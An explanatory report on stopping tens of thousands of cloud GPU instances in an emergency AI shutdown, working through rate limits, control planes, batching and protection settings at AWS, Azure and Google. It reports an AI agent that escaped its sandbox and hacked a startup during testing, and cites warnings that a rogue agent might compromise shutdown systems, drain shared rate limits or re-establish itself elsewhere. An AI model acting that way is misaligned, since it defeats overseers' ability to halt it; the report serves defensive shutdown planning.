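# Stopping thousands of cloud GPU instances at once: API limits, control planes and the time until hardware is idle

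## Accelerator fleets and the path of a stop command

Developers train and run the largest AI models on accelerators, chips made for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Amazon and Google also design their own accelerators. Many developers rent accelerators from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft or Oracle that runs data centres and rents out the servers in them. Halting a model on rented hardware means stopping those servers, and a large fleet has tens of thousands. Stopping one server is routine and takes seconds to minutes. The time to stop a whole fleet depends on how many requests the provider's interface accepts, how fast the provider's software processes them, how each server shuts down, and how anyone confirms that the chips are idle.

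### Instances, hosts and control planes

An instance is a server rented from a cloud provider, and it comes in two forms. A virtual instance, or virtual machine, is a share of a physical server. The provider's hypervisor, software that divides the server and keeps its tenants apart, presents that share to the customer as a complete computer. On large GPU servers, one virtual instance usually takes the whole server, including all eight GPUs, and the customer's operating system (the guest) works with the chips directly. The hypervisor still runs underneath, though, and can end the guest much as an operating system ends a program.

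A bare-metal instance is a whole physical server without the provider's hypervisor. The customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware, so the provider has to stop the instance from outside that operating system. One way is through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server that can switch the power on or off remotely.

Each instance runs on a physical server called its host. Each host has a host agent, which is the provider's own software or controller card and carries out the provider's instructions. At AWS, the host agent is a set of cards called Nitro. Hosts are grouped into separately powered zones, and several zones make up a region, a geographic group of data centres. Each region has its own control plane, the software that creates, changes and deletes instances and records which customer holds which host. Customers reach the control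 plane through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that programs send over the network.

A running instance does not need the control plane to keep running. Providers design their clouds this way so that a fault in the management software does not take down every customer's website. The same design makes a fleet harder to stop, because the accelerators keep computing if the control plane is overloaded or broken.

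### How large the fleets are

Amazon says Project Rainier, a cluster it built with the AI developer Anthropic as main user, has nearly half a million of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips in all. According to Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic*, four servers form a 64-chip unit, so each server has 16 chips. At that ratio, Rainier would have about 31,000 servers, and one million chips would take about 62,500.

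Other fleets are similar in size or larger. Oracle (2025) announced a cluster design for up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs, on campuses within a two-kilometre radius, and is deploying it with OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Some developers own their hardware. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of GPUs and should reach roughly one million, according to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). SpaceXAI is to add another 660,000 GPUs during 2026, which would bring its total to nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). An owner can switch off its own machines without going through a cloud provider, but SpaceX now also acts as a provider by renting out capacity. Google is to pay it $920 million a month from October 2026 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related resources, according to a regulatory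 filing summarised in *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (Huxiu, 2026).

The number of commands depends on the number of instances, and so on how many accelerators each one holds.

| Accelerator | Examples of machine types | Accelerators per instance | Instances for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or B200 | AWS P5 and P6-B200, Google A4, Microsoft ND H100 v5 | 8 | 12,500 |
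| Nvidia GB200 | AWS P6e-GB200, Google A4X, Microsoft ND GB200 v6 | 4 | 25,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | AWS Trn2 | 16 | 6,250 |

Each four-GPU machine is part of a larger unit in which 72 GPUs act as a single accelerator, as Lee and colleagues describe Meta's version. Cloud providers rent out this unit as 18 separate instances, each of which has its own identifier and operating system and needs its own stop command. Newer hardware has therefore doubled the number of instances to stop for a given number of GPUs.

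The worked examples from here on use a reference fleet of 100,000 GPUs in a single region, divided into 12,500 eight-GPU instances or, in a variant, 25,000 four-GPU instances. This fleet is close to the size of Google's rental from SpaceX and well below the largest fleets.

Assuming a single region is a simplification. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centres, and that network suppliers aim to link them across regions. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cites a source who said Rainier is already spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Spreading out a fleet could shorten the stopping time, because separate control planes can work in parallel, or lengthen it, because the operator then needs a complete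 list of places to send commands to.

Some of the 12,500 servers will be faulty at any given moment. During training runs on Prometheus, Lee and colleagues measured one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, later improved to one per more than 54,000. At the better rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have an interruption about every 32 minutes, so about one new fault would occur on average during a half-hour stop, in addition to those already present. Many of these faults don't prevent a server from carrying out a stop command, but those that do are a likely source of stragglers, servers still running after the rest of the fleet has stopped.

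### What happens to one stop command

Suppose an operator wants to shut down one virtual instance with eight GPUs. Cloud providers disclose only some details of how their control planes work, but the main steps are much the same at all of them.

The operator's program sends a signed request to the region's API, naming the instance by its identifier. The control plane's front-end servers check the signature, the sender's permissions, whether the account has sent too many requests lately, and whether the instance is protected against deletion. The rate limit is usually a token bucket, which allows a burst of requests and then a steady flow. If any check fails, the API returns an error and leaves the instance unchanged. Otherwise, it replies within moments. AWS returns the instance's new state, "shutting-down"; Google returns the record of an operation in progress; Microsoft returns an "accepted"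 code and an address where the program can check progress. All of these replies can arrive while the GPUs are still at full load.

Next, the control plane writes the intended state to its database and queues the work. Queueing adds little delay for one instance, but may account for most of the total time when stops for 12,500 instances arrive together. A worker process then takes the task, looks up the host and sends the instruction to the host agent, retrying if the agent doesn't answer.

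The host agent signals the guest to shut down, as if someone had pressed the power button. The guest's programs get a grace period to save their work and exit, and then the hypervisor terminates the guest. In a forced stop, the hypervisor terminates the guest immediately. Finally, the host agent detaches the disks and the network, resets the accelerators, clears their memory and reports to the control plane, which can then return the host to the pool of free capacity.

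People may say that a server "has stopped" at any of four moments along this path:

1. The request is accepted: the API has replied without an error.
2. The status changes: the control plane's record reads "stopping", and later "stopped" or "terminated".
3. The computation ends: the customer's programs on that server no longer run.
4. The hardware is idle: measurements, and not only the status field, show no customer computation on the accelerator.

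The status field causes much of the confusion. It changes at least twice, when the stop begins and when the control plane records it as complete, and providers use different names for these states. Google shows "TERMINATED" for a virtual machine that is stopped but can start again. If a host failure cuts off the host's agent, the field may stay at "stopping" for a long time, whether or not the GPUs are still running.

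The third and fourth moments are usually close together on one server. A GPU works through a queue of tasks from the main processor, so it can keep running briefly after the program that queued them has died, until a reset clears the queue. Across a fleet, the gap can be much longer. The GPUs in a large training job work in lockstep, and Lee and colleagues note that trouble on a single host can stop the entire job. Shutting down a few hundred servers could therefore halt all progress while thousands of other GPUs keep running, waiting for the ones that were shut down.

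Serving a model to users (inference) is different because many copies run side by side, and the rest keep running when one stops. Albergotti reported that most of the Trainium2 chips running Claude were doing inference. To stop a fleet like that, the command has to reach every copy, including the slowest to respond.

### Stop, deallocate, terminate and suspend

Each provider offers several ways to end an instance. All of them stop the computation, but they differ in what data survives on the local disks (the fast drives inside the server) and in who has a claim on the hardware afterwards.

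| Operation | Data on local disks | Hold on the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (Amazon, Google) | Normally lost | Released, unless the customer has reserved capacity |
| Stop without deallocating (Microsoft) | Normally kept | Kept; the customer goes on paying |
| Stop (Oracle, GPU servers) | Kept | Kept; the customer goes on paying |
| Deallocate (Microsoft) | Lost | Released, unless the customer has reserved capacity |
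| Terminate, or delete | Lost | Released; reserved capacity returns to the customer's reserve |
| Suspend, or hibernate | Normally lost, but the contents of memory survive | Released, unless the customer has reserved capacity |

Suspending would be useful in an emergency because it freezes a computation in a state that investigators could examine or the owner could resume, but it is hardly available for these machines. Google does not allow it on virtual machines with GPUs, and Amazon restricts it to instances with less than 150 GiB of memory, while an eight-GPU server has about two terabytes. The remaining options are stopping and terminating. A hurried termination destroys the data on the server's local disks, which on an AWS P5 server hold some 30 terabytes, enough for recent copies of a model's weights and the logs of what the model was doing.

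What happens to the hardware next depends on whether the customer still holds it. Released servers go back on sale. Reserved servers stay with the same customer, whose software may start replacement instances within minutes unless the provider blocks it. If an instance is stopped but its server is still held, the server sits empty, and anyone with the right credentials can start the instance again. Terminating an instance is more final than stopping it, but does not by itself keep the GPUs idle.

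### The kill-switch debate of 2026

Interest in shutting down AI systems grew in July 2026, after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology startup during testing. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had escaped its sandbox, and reports that two members of Congress responded with a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that by September AI companies were building ways to stop AI systems in an emergency, but researchers did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

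Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing the same worldwide is almost impossible. The reference fleet falls between these cases because it has one provider and a known location, but 12,500 cables to unplug. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could be designed to stop working unless it receives a message every minute. Cloud instances instead run until a stop command reaches them, so a lost command prolongs the computation.

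Vermeer also doubts that companies would use a switch if they had one, because of what a shutdown would cost them. Under the Google contract, 110,000 GPUs cost $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per GPU per hour. At that rate, the reference fleet costs about $1.15 million for every hour it is idle, before counting any lost business.

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, November 2026), describes levels of intervention from hardware and physical infrastructure up to software and communications. Each level has an owner with the technical control to act, and the possible actions range from surgical to blunt. At the infrastructure level, they range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting an entire data centre. Terminating instances belongs at this level, with the cloud provider as owner. The provider can stop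 a single server, or repeat the step until the whole fleet is stopped, without affecting other customers.

Feldgoise and colleagues also list what a shutdown order must settle, including where the incident originates, which mechanism is least disruptive, and how to verify the result. A provider's records show which account holds which host, but not which model is running there, so the machines are easy to find only once someone has named the account. Verifying the result means confirming that the shutdown has reached the fourth moment described above, not just the second.

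The other paper, *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), is about electricity. Published in October as a white paper by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, it lists six escalating responses to an AI system out of control: detection and monitoring; voluntary network disconnection or revocation of credentials; shutdown of the model by its developer; shutdown of the facility by the data-centre operator; compelled network disconnection; and disconnection from the electrical grid. Cloud providers have a role only in the second response, and none of the six mentions terminating instances.

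Terminating instances through the cloud provider fits best between the third and fourth rungs. According to Colgan and colleagues, shutdown by the developer fails when copies are running on infrastructure the developer does not control. A cloud provider can end such copies if they are on its own servers. Shutting the facility would also end them, but it would stop everybody else's work in the building too. Terminating instances also avoids a weakness of the last rung, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection.

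Some weaknesses of the neighbouring rungs also apply to terminating instances. The provider may be unwilling or hard to reach, and Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI agent might compromise the IT systems that would carry out a shutdown order, which for instances means the control plane. Their example is an agent running on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, where tenants install their own servers. If no cloud provider manages those machines, there is no instance to terminate, and the remaining options are to act through the tenant, the building or the grid.

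Colgan and colleagues add that, at every level, a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The agent has still more time between the order and the moment the last GPU goes idle. The first minutes of that delay are spent getting thousands of requests through the API's rate limits.

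## How API rate limits set a minimum time

A region's control plane serves many customers, and one customer's runaway script could slow it down for the others. Providers therefore cap how quickly each customer can send commands. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* cites performance and fair usage as the reasons for the caps on EC2, the Amazon service that rents out instances. The caps apply to commands from command-line tools, third-party programs and the web console.

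API rate limits set a minimum time for stopping a fleet, however quickly the servers shut down. That minimum is the time from the first stop request until the control plane accepts the last one. The first servers may have been off for several minutes by then, but the last one still has to shut down.

### The token bucket

Most of these caps work as token buckets. Each request uses a token, and requests fail when the bucket is empty. The provider adds tokens at a steady rate until the bucket is full.

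Call the bucket's size B, the refill rate r and the number of instances N, and suppose that each instance costs one token. If the bucket is full at the start and the operator spends every token as soon as it arrives, then after t seconds the operator has spent B + rt tokens. The last instance gets its token when that sum reaches N, so the minimum time is

T = max(0, (N − B)/r)

The "max" covers fleets smaller than the bucket, whose requests the API can accept at once. For large fleets, the minimum time depends almost entirely on the refill rate.

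The formula also assumes that nothing else is using the bucket. If other software in the account uses u tokens a second, the operator gets only r − u, and the bucket may be partly empty at the start. AWS attributes requests from all of an account's users to the account, according to its *Troubleshooting API request errors*. A faulty script, or an AI agent with valid credentials, could therefore slow a stop by sending many pointless requests of the same type. Revoking those credentials first would be worth the few seconds it takes.

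### Amazon: one limit on requests, another on instances

AWS limits its terminate command, TerminateInstances, with two token buckets. The first counts requests, holds 100 tokens and refills at 5 a second. The second counts the instances those requests affect, holds 1,000 tokens and refills at 20 a second. The two counts differ because one request can name many instances.

If an operator sends a separate request for each of the reference fleet's 12,500 instances, the request bucket sets the minimum time, which is (12,500 − 100)/5 = 2,480 seconds, or about 41 minutes. If the operator groups the instances, the instance bucket becomes the limit and the minimum falls to (12,500 − 1,000)/20 = 575 seconds, a little under ten minutes. Groups of five are large enough for this, because the request bucket alone would then need only 480 seconds. For the variant with 25,000 four-GPU instances, the grouped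 minimum is 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. That is more than twice as long for twice as many instances, because the burst covers a smaller share of the fleet.

These bucket sizes come from AWS's documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud, and AWS lists the same ones for its China regions. They may not hold everywhere, since AWS warns that the maximum request rate can vary across regions. A plan for a real stop would need confirmed figures for the region and account concerned.

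An operator can go faster without asking AWS for anything by terminating half the fleet and stopping the other half. The stop command, StopInstances, has its own instance bucket, also with 1,000 tokens and a refill of 20 a second, so the two commands together allow a burst of 2,000 instances and then 40 a second. This lowers the minimum to (12,500 − 2,000)/40 = 262.5 seconds, or 575 seconds for the four-GPU variant.

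The drawback is that the fleet ends up in two different states. Stopped instances can start again, so the operator may want to terminate them once the urgent part is over. But restarting is slow. AWS lets an account start 1,000 instances at once but only two a second after that, so restarting all 12,500 would take at least 96 minutes. At the default limits, an operator who stops a fleet by mistake spends far longer restarting it than stopping it.

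AWS counts tokens separately for each account and each region, so a fleet spread over several of them has several sets of buckets. The parts can stop in parallel, and the slowest part determines the total:

T = max over all parts i of max(0, (Nᵢ − Bᵢ)/rᵢ)

With an even split over k accounts with the same limits, this becomes (N/k − B)/r, or zero if each part fits inside its bucket. Two accounts of 6,250 instances need 262.5 seconds each, and five accounts of 2,500 need 75 seconds each. With thirteen accounts, each has fewer than 1,000 instances, so all the instances could go through in the first burst. An uneven split saves much less time. With 10,000 instances in one account and 2,500 in another, the larger account still takes 450 seconds.

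The customer has to decide how to split the fleet across accounts when building it, because an instance can't move to another account during an emergency. Copies of a model that serve users independently are easy to divide this way, but a training job is harder to divide because its GPUs all exchange data. The operator also needs working credentials for every account, and the instances in a forgotten account will keep running.

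### Microsoft: two layers of limits

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a request has to pass two sets of limits. Azure Resource Manager, which receives requests for all of Azure's services, applies the first. The service that manages the particular type of resource applies the second. For servers, that service is the Compute Resource Provider.

According to Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*, the first layer lets each service principal, the identity under which a program signs in, send 200 delete requests at once to a subscription (Microsoft's unit for a customer's account) and then 10 a second. With one service principal and one request per server, deleting the reference fleet takes at least (12,500 − 200)/10 = 1,230 seconds, or 20.5 minutes, and deleting the four-GPU variant takes about 41 minutes.

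Using more service principals speeds up deletion, but Microsoft also caps the whole subscription at fifteen times the allowance of one service principal. An operator who had prepared fifteen service principals in advance could therefore send 3,000 deletions at once and 150 a second afterwards, and would get the whole reference fleet past this layer in 63 seconds. The limit on each service principal also helps in an emergency, because a rogue program signed in under one of them can use up only its own share of the subscription's allowance, whereas on AWS it could drain the bucket shared by everyone in the account.

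Microsoft began moving subscriptions to these limits in 2024. The older system allowed 15,000 deletions an hour, and Microsoft describes the new one as a 2.4-fold increase, which is correct over a full hour. But the new system can be slower for a sudden stop. Because the old limit counted deletions by the hour, an operator with an unused allowance could have sent all 12,500 immediately, while a single service principal needs 20 minutes to send them under the new bucket.

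Powering off and deallocating don't delete anything, so they appear to count as writes at this layer. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting API throttling errors* directs customers to the write counter for any request that is not a read, and the current limits count only deletions separately. The write and delete buckets are the same size, so a single service principal could delete half the fleet and deallocate the other half in (12,500 − 400)/20 = 605 seconds, about ten minutes.

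The second layer may well be the tighter one. Microsoft announced in *Introducing new compute throttling policies* (KanikaS, 2023) that the Compute Resource Provider was switching to token buckets that refill once a minute. One kind of bucket applies to each machine and another to all requests in a subscription and region. Suppose, for illustration, that the regional bucket allowed 1,500 deletions at once and then 500 a minute. The reference fleet would take at least (12,500 − 1,500)/500 = 22 minutes, and the four-GPU variant at least 47. Extra service principals would not shorten these times, because this layer counts all the subscription's requests together.

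An operator can find out which compute limits a command counts against by sending it once and reading the reply. Azure's reply headers list each of these limits and how much of it remains. Microsoft's sample reply to a request to delete a scale set, which is a group of virtual machines managed as one, lists four limits, with between 107 and 4,720 requests remaining. Powering off a test machine and then deallocating it would show whether the two commands share a limit. The test needs repeating from time to time because the names of the limits can change, and KanikaS advises customers not to rely on them.

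The bucket for each machine is not an obstacle if the machine needs only one command, but it could become one if a program keeps resending that command. In KanikaS's worked example, which concerns updates to a machine, the bucket holds 12 tokens and gains four a minute, so a program that retries rapidly would empty it in seconds.

Microsoft's Scheduled Actions service also sends power commands for the customer, at exactly the rate the subscription allows, and retries those that fail for temporary reasons. Each action covers up to 5,000 virtual machines, so the reference fleet would need three actions. The operator does not have to write software to pace the commands, but the same rate limit still applies.

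### Google: quotas by the minute and operations in flight

Google's limits apply to each project, the unit in which a customer groups its resources, and include a quota of requests per minute. The quota refills all at once at the start of each clock minute, according to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits*, so a project that runs out at 10:00:15 has to wait until 10:01:00.

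The minimum time then depends on when the operator starts. With a quota of Q requests a minute, N requests need N/Q minutes' worth of quota, rounded up to a whole number. The first minute's quota is available immediately and each of the others at the next minute mark. If the operator starts s seconds into a minute, the last batch goes out after

T = 60 × (⌈N/Q⌉ − 1) − s seconds

Google doesn't list a general default for the quota that covers deletions, so this example assumes 1,500 requests a minute. At one machine per request, the reference fleet needs nine minutes' worth of quota. An operator who starts at 10:00:15 sends the last batch at 10:08:00, after 7 minutes and 45 seconds. Starting at 10:00:59 would take less time, because two full quotas would become available within about a second.

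Google's other limit caps the number of operations that have begun but not yet finished. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas* gives a default of 500 per project and region for each type of operation, with a list of exceptions. Stopping an instance is not on the list, so the default applies. Deleting an instance is listed without a number, but customers can look up their own project's value in Google's console. A further cap covers all types of operation together, so stopping half of a fleet and deleting the other half may save less time than it does on AWS.

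A cap on operations in flight says nothing directly about speed. To get a rate from it, one needs Little's law, a result from queueing theory that holds for any system in a steady state: the average number of items inside equals the rate at which they pass through, multiplied by the average time each one spends there. Turned around, it gives

throughput = operations in flight / time per operation

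If each stop takes 60 seconds, a project with 500 stops in flight completes 500/60, or about 8.3, a second. The operator can send 500 requests at once, and after that only as earlier operations finish. This works like a token bucket with a burst of 500 and a refill rate of 8.3 a second, so by the earlier formula Google accepts the last request after (12,500 − 500)/8.3 seconds, or about 24 minutes. The last stop then takes another minute.

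The wait is 12 minutes if each stop takes 30 seconds, and 48 minutes if each takes two minutes. On AWS, a slow shutdown doesn't delay the next request, because the bucket refills regardless. Under Google's cap, a long grace period delays machines that haven't yet received their stop command. If the operator can accept losing unsaved work, forcing the first machines off quickly would speed up the whole queue.

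Hung operations also cause more delay. If 1% of the reference fleet, or 125 machines, got stuck while stopping, they could occupy a quarter of the 500 places. Throughput would then fall by a quarter until the stuck operations timed out.

The table compares the minimum times so far. Each row shows the minimum time if that limit were the only one. When several limits apply to the same command, the slowest one determines the minimum time.

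| Limit | Burst | Rate after the burst | 12,500 instances | 25,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS terminate, one instance per request | 100 | 5 a second | 41 min | 83 min |
| AWS terminate, grouped | 1,000 | 20 a second | 9 min 35 s | 20 min |
| AWS terminate and stop together, grouped | 2,000 | 40 a second | 4 min 23 s | 9 min 35 s |
| Azure Resource Manager, one service principal | 200 | 10 a second | 20 min 30 s | 41 min |
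| Azure Resource Manager, fifteen service principals | 3,000 | 150 a second | 1 min 3 s | 2 min 27 s |
| Azure compute layer (assumed figures) | 1,500 | 500 a minute | 22 min | 47 min |
| Google requests per minute (assumed quota) | 1,500 | 1,500 at each minute mark | 7–8 min | 15–16 min |
| Google stops in flight (cap of 500, assumed 60 s each) | 500 | 8.3 a second | 24 min | 49 min |

### What happens to rejected requests

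An operator who ignores the limits and sends every request at once will get thousands of errors. AWS returns the error code RequestLimitExceeded. Azure returns HTTP status 429 (Too Many Requests) with the number of seconds to wait. A program that retries before then gets another rejection and a new waiting time.

Google returns status 403 when a request exceeds either of its two limits. On most of the web, that status means the sender lacks permission, so a program written to give up on permission errors would abandon the request when it only needed to wait. Both limits also produce the same general reason, rateLimitExceeded, and only the error's detailed fields show which limit was hit. If it was the per-minute quota, the operator should wait for the next minute mark, but if it was the in-flight cap, the operator has to wait for running operations to finish.

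The standard way to retry is exponential backoff, in which the program waits one second after the first failure, then two, four, eight, and so on. The growing waits reduce the load on a control plane that is already rejecting requests. With backoff alone, a thousand clients rejected at the same instant will all retry together one second later and again two seconds after that. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait, which spreads the retries out.

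AWS recommends backoff with a maximum delay and a maximum number of retries, and its software libraries retry automatically. This suits everyday programs, which run short of tokens only briefly, but a retry limit can make an emergency stop fail. Suppose a program sends stop requests for the whole reference fleet at once and retries each request up to five times, after waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. The last retry comes 31 seconds after the start. By then the instance bucket has released at most 1,000 + 20 × 31 = 1,620 tokens, so at least 10,880 instances are still running when the program stops retrying. A stop program has to keep retrying until the whole fleet has stopped, whatever its usual settings.

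Waiting too long also slows the stop, because a full bucket can't hold new tokens. From empty, AWS's request bucket fills in 20 seconds and its instance bucket in 50. If every part of the program sleeps for a minute, 1,200 tokens are added to the instance bucket but it can hold only 1,000, so ten seconds' worth of tokens is lost. A maximum delay below 20 seconds would avoid this for both buckets.

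Pacing the requests from the start works better than recovering from errors. A single program that knows the limits can send the first 1,000 terminations immediately and then 20 a second, with few rejections. Microsoft similarly recommends that heavy users slow down on their own when their remaining allowance runs low. It also warns that rapid retry loops can use up a subscription's allowance and block other programs that use the same subscription.

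Requests to check progress also count against rate limits. Microsoft's documentation shows an error from 2018 in which a client had made 1,238 resource-intensive read requests in a period that allowed 300, and had to wait 20 minutes before trying again. The newer one-minute windows shorten such lockouts, but a monitoring program that queries every machine separately can still be locked out. On AWS, checking each of the 12,500 instances with a separate request would take more than ten minutes per round at the usual limit for read requests. AWS suggests waiting a few minutes before the first check, or subscribing to notifications of state changes. It also notes that the effect of one command may not be visible to the next, so a program that rebuilds its list of running instances too soon will use tokens on machines it has already terminated.

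### Raising the limits in advance

Customers can ask for higher limits. On AWS, they open a support case that names each command and states whether to raise its request limit or its instance limit. If an operator stops one instance per request, the request limit is causing the delay, so raising the instance limit won't help.

AWS advises customers to ask for at most three times the existing limit in a single request, and to prioritize the refill rate over the bucket size. In the formula, the refill rate has the larger effect. For the reference fleet, tripling the instance bucket to 3,000 cuts the minimum time from 575 seconds to 475, while tripling the refill rate to 60 a second cuts it to 192. Doing both cuts it to 158 seconds, provided that each API request names at least 12 instances when requests are limited to five a second.

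Getting stop requests for the whole fleet accepted in under a minute would take more than one round of rate increases. With a bucket of 3,000, the refill rate would have to be about 158 a second, nearly eight times the default. A customer who tripled the rate twice would reach 180 a second and could get all the requests accepted in 53 seconds.

On its form for requesting a limit increase, AWS asks for the hour when throttling or use peaked and, if available, examples of rejected requests. A customer who has never stopped the fleet in an emergency or a drill will have neither. AWS's instructions give no turnaround time, so customers can't count on getting an increase during an incident.

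Google Cloud customers can request a higher per-minute quota through the console, but *Troubleshoot Compute Engine concurrent operations quota* describes the caps on in-flight operations as system limits, which customers cannot change. It suggests running fewer operations at once. For an emergency stop, the remaining option is to split the fleet across several projects. With 25 projects of 500 machines each, this cap would not prevent any stop from starting immediately.

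Higher limits also let an intruder with stolen credentials terminate instances faster. At AWS's default limits, an intruder with permission to terminate instances could destroy 3,400 of them in the first two minutes. Tripling both the bucket and the refill rate raises that number to 10,200, most of the reference fleet. The default limits slow an emergency stop, but they also give the owner some time to notice a malicious one. An owner who wants the faster stop should restrict permission to terminate instances to very few identities.

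### Why the provider need not wait

All of these limits apply to customers, through their accounts, subscriptions or projects. The provider sets the limits and can raise an account's allowance during an incident. It can also give instructions from inside the control plane, where no customer's allowance applies. The 575 seconds on AWS is therefore the minimum for a customer using the default limits, and the provider could in principle be much faster.

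The time a provider would save by lifting its customer limits depends on how quickly the region's control plane can process stops, which can't be inferred from those limits. AWS allows one account 20 terminations a second, and a region has many accounts, so its total capacity is presumably well above that. But the limits also protect the control plane from sudden floods of requests. A provider that lifts them and sends 12,500 stops at once loses that protection when it most needs the control plane to work.

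## Batch requests, protection settings and automatic replacement

Naming several instances in each request cuts the reference fleet's minimum time on AWS from 41 minutes to under ten, but one bad entry can make a whole batch fail. Customers can turn on settings that block the terminate command, and many fleets run under software that starts a new instance whenever one ends. An operator who hasn't planned for these problems could send every command within ten minutes and still have thousands of GPUs running.

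### One request, many instances

According to AWS's *TerminateInstances*, one terminate call can include up to 1,000 instances, so thirteen calls could cover the reference fleet. Batching reduces the number of requests but not the number of instance tokens used. AWS recommends batches smaller than the maximum.

If a request contains a single incorrect ID, AWS terminates none of the instances in it, so smaller batches limit the damage from errors. In a fleet this size, a list of IDs from the day before probably includes servers that have since failed and whose IDs AWS no longer recognises, because terminated instances stay visible for about an hour.

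If a list of 12,500 IDs contains ten wrong ones, scattered at random, a batch of 1,000 has a 57% chance of containing at least one, so about 7,000 instances would keep running after the first attempt. With batches of 50, the chance is 4%, and about 500 instances would keep running. The smaller batches add no time, because 250 requests fit easily within the request limit. They also start sooner, because once the opening burst has emptied the instance bucket, a batch of 50 waits 2.5 seconds for enough tokens, compared with 50 seconds for a batch of 1,000.

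Termination protection is a setting that blocks the terminate command for one instance. If a batch request includes a protected instance, AWS leaves all the batch's instances in that zone running. It still terminates the batch's instances in zones where none of them is protected, but reports the request as failed, so a program that reads only the overall result would miss those terminations. A training cluster usually sits in one zone to keep the connections between its GPUs short, so a single protected instance would prevent its whole batch from being terminated.

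The operator can safely resend a failed batch, because AWS accepts a second request to terminate the same instance and the repeat has no further effect. If the cause of the failure isn't obvious, the program can split the batch in half, send both halves and keep splitting whichever half fails. Six rounds are enough to isolate one bad entry among 50, and the first round terminates about half the batch. AWS also offers a dry run, which checks whether the sender has permission to terminate the instances but leaves them running. Running this check before an emergency would reveal missing permissions.

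### Stopping a whole group

Customers seldom manage thousands of instances individually. On AWS, they can put instances in Auto Scaling groups, each with a minimum, maximum and desired number of instances. AWS launches or terminates instances to match the desired number. An operator can empty a group by setting its minimum and desired numbers to zero, according to AWS's *DeleteAutoScalingGroup*. This takes one request per group and doesn't require a list of instance IDs.

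The operator can also delete the group. An ordinary deletion fails while the group has instances, but a forced deletion terminates them too. AWS's *Delete your Auto Scaling infrastructure* gives "a few minutes" for this, which is little help in planning for a group of thousands, so a customer would have to time a forced deletion in a drill.

AWS introduced deletion protection for groups in January 2026, along with a permission condition for forced deletion, according to AWS's *EC2 Auto Scaling Introduces New Mechanisms for Group Deletion Protection* (2026). The protection is off by default. A customer can set it to block all deletion, or to block only forced deletion and still allow empty groups to be deleted. AWS's *Configure deletion protection for your Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling resources* states that neither level affects scaling, so an operator can set a fully protected group to zero without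 removing the protection. Removing it takes one request per group. The permission condition may be a bigger obstacle, because a customer can use it to deny forced deletion to particular users, who may include the person on duty.

Azure's equivalent of an Auto Scaling group is a scale set, and one request can deallocate machines throughout a set (Microsoft, *Virtual Machine Scale Sets*). In Microsoft's China cloud, a subscription can delete, power off or deallocate 525 scale sets at once and then 175 a minute, according to Microsoft's table of compute limits. If the reference fleet were in 13 sets of up to 1,000 machines, the operator would need only 13 requests.

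Those requests might still hit a limit, because Microsoft can count one scale-set request several times. Two of the four limits in its sample reply, for "batched VM requests" and "queued VM operations", have 3,704 and 4,720 counts remaining. Their names suggest that they track individual machines. If each machine used one count, that subscription could delete three sets of 1,000 machines before it had to wait. The reply also gives the number of counts a request used, so deleting a small test set would show whether each machine uses one.

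For single machines, Microsoft's China table lists a limit of 1,500 deletions or deallocations at once and then 500 a minute, as assumed in the earlier 22-minute example. Powering off single machines has a separate limit of the same size, so an operator could power off half the fleet, deallocate the other half, and get all the requests through this layer in about ten minutes. This doesn't work inside a scale set, because powering off and deallocating individual machines there count against the same limit.

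Azure's Scheduled Actions service accepts machines in batches of 100, so the reference fleet needs 125 batches. The service can stop, start or hibernate machines, and it returns a separate operation ID for each one so that the operator can follow its progress (TravisCragg_MSFT, 2025, *Announcing General Availability of Scheduled Actions for Azure Virtual Machines*). It cannot delete them. A newer set of bulk actions can delete and deallocate machines, according to the reference for Microsoft's *@azure/arm-computebulkactions package*. But Microsoft still labels its bulk actions software a public preview and expects later releases to break compatibility, so an emergency tool should not depend on it alone.

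An operator can set the target size of a Google managed instance group to zero with one request. Google also rents out its own accelerators, called TPUs, in slices that can span many machines, and one request deletes a whole slice. On any of these clouds, a group request saves the operator from sending thousands of commands, but the control plane still has to shut down every machine in the group.

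### The cost of termination protection

AWS leaves termination protection off by default, and customers switch it on to prevent accidents. AWS's *ModifyInstanceAttribute* describes the command that lifts it, which takes one instance and one attribute per call and has no batch form. AWS's general rate for changes is 50 calls at once and then 5 a second. Lifting the protection from the whole reference fleet therefore takes at least

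(12,500 − 50)/5 = 2,490 seconds

or about 41 minutes, more than four times the 575 seconds for the terminations themselves. For the variant with 25,000 four-GPU instances, it takes 83 minutes. The operator can terminate instances as their protection comes off, so the two times overlap, and the total stays close to 41 minutes instead of rising to 51.

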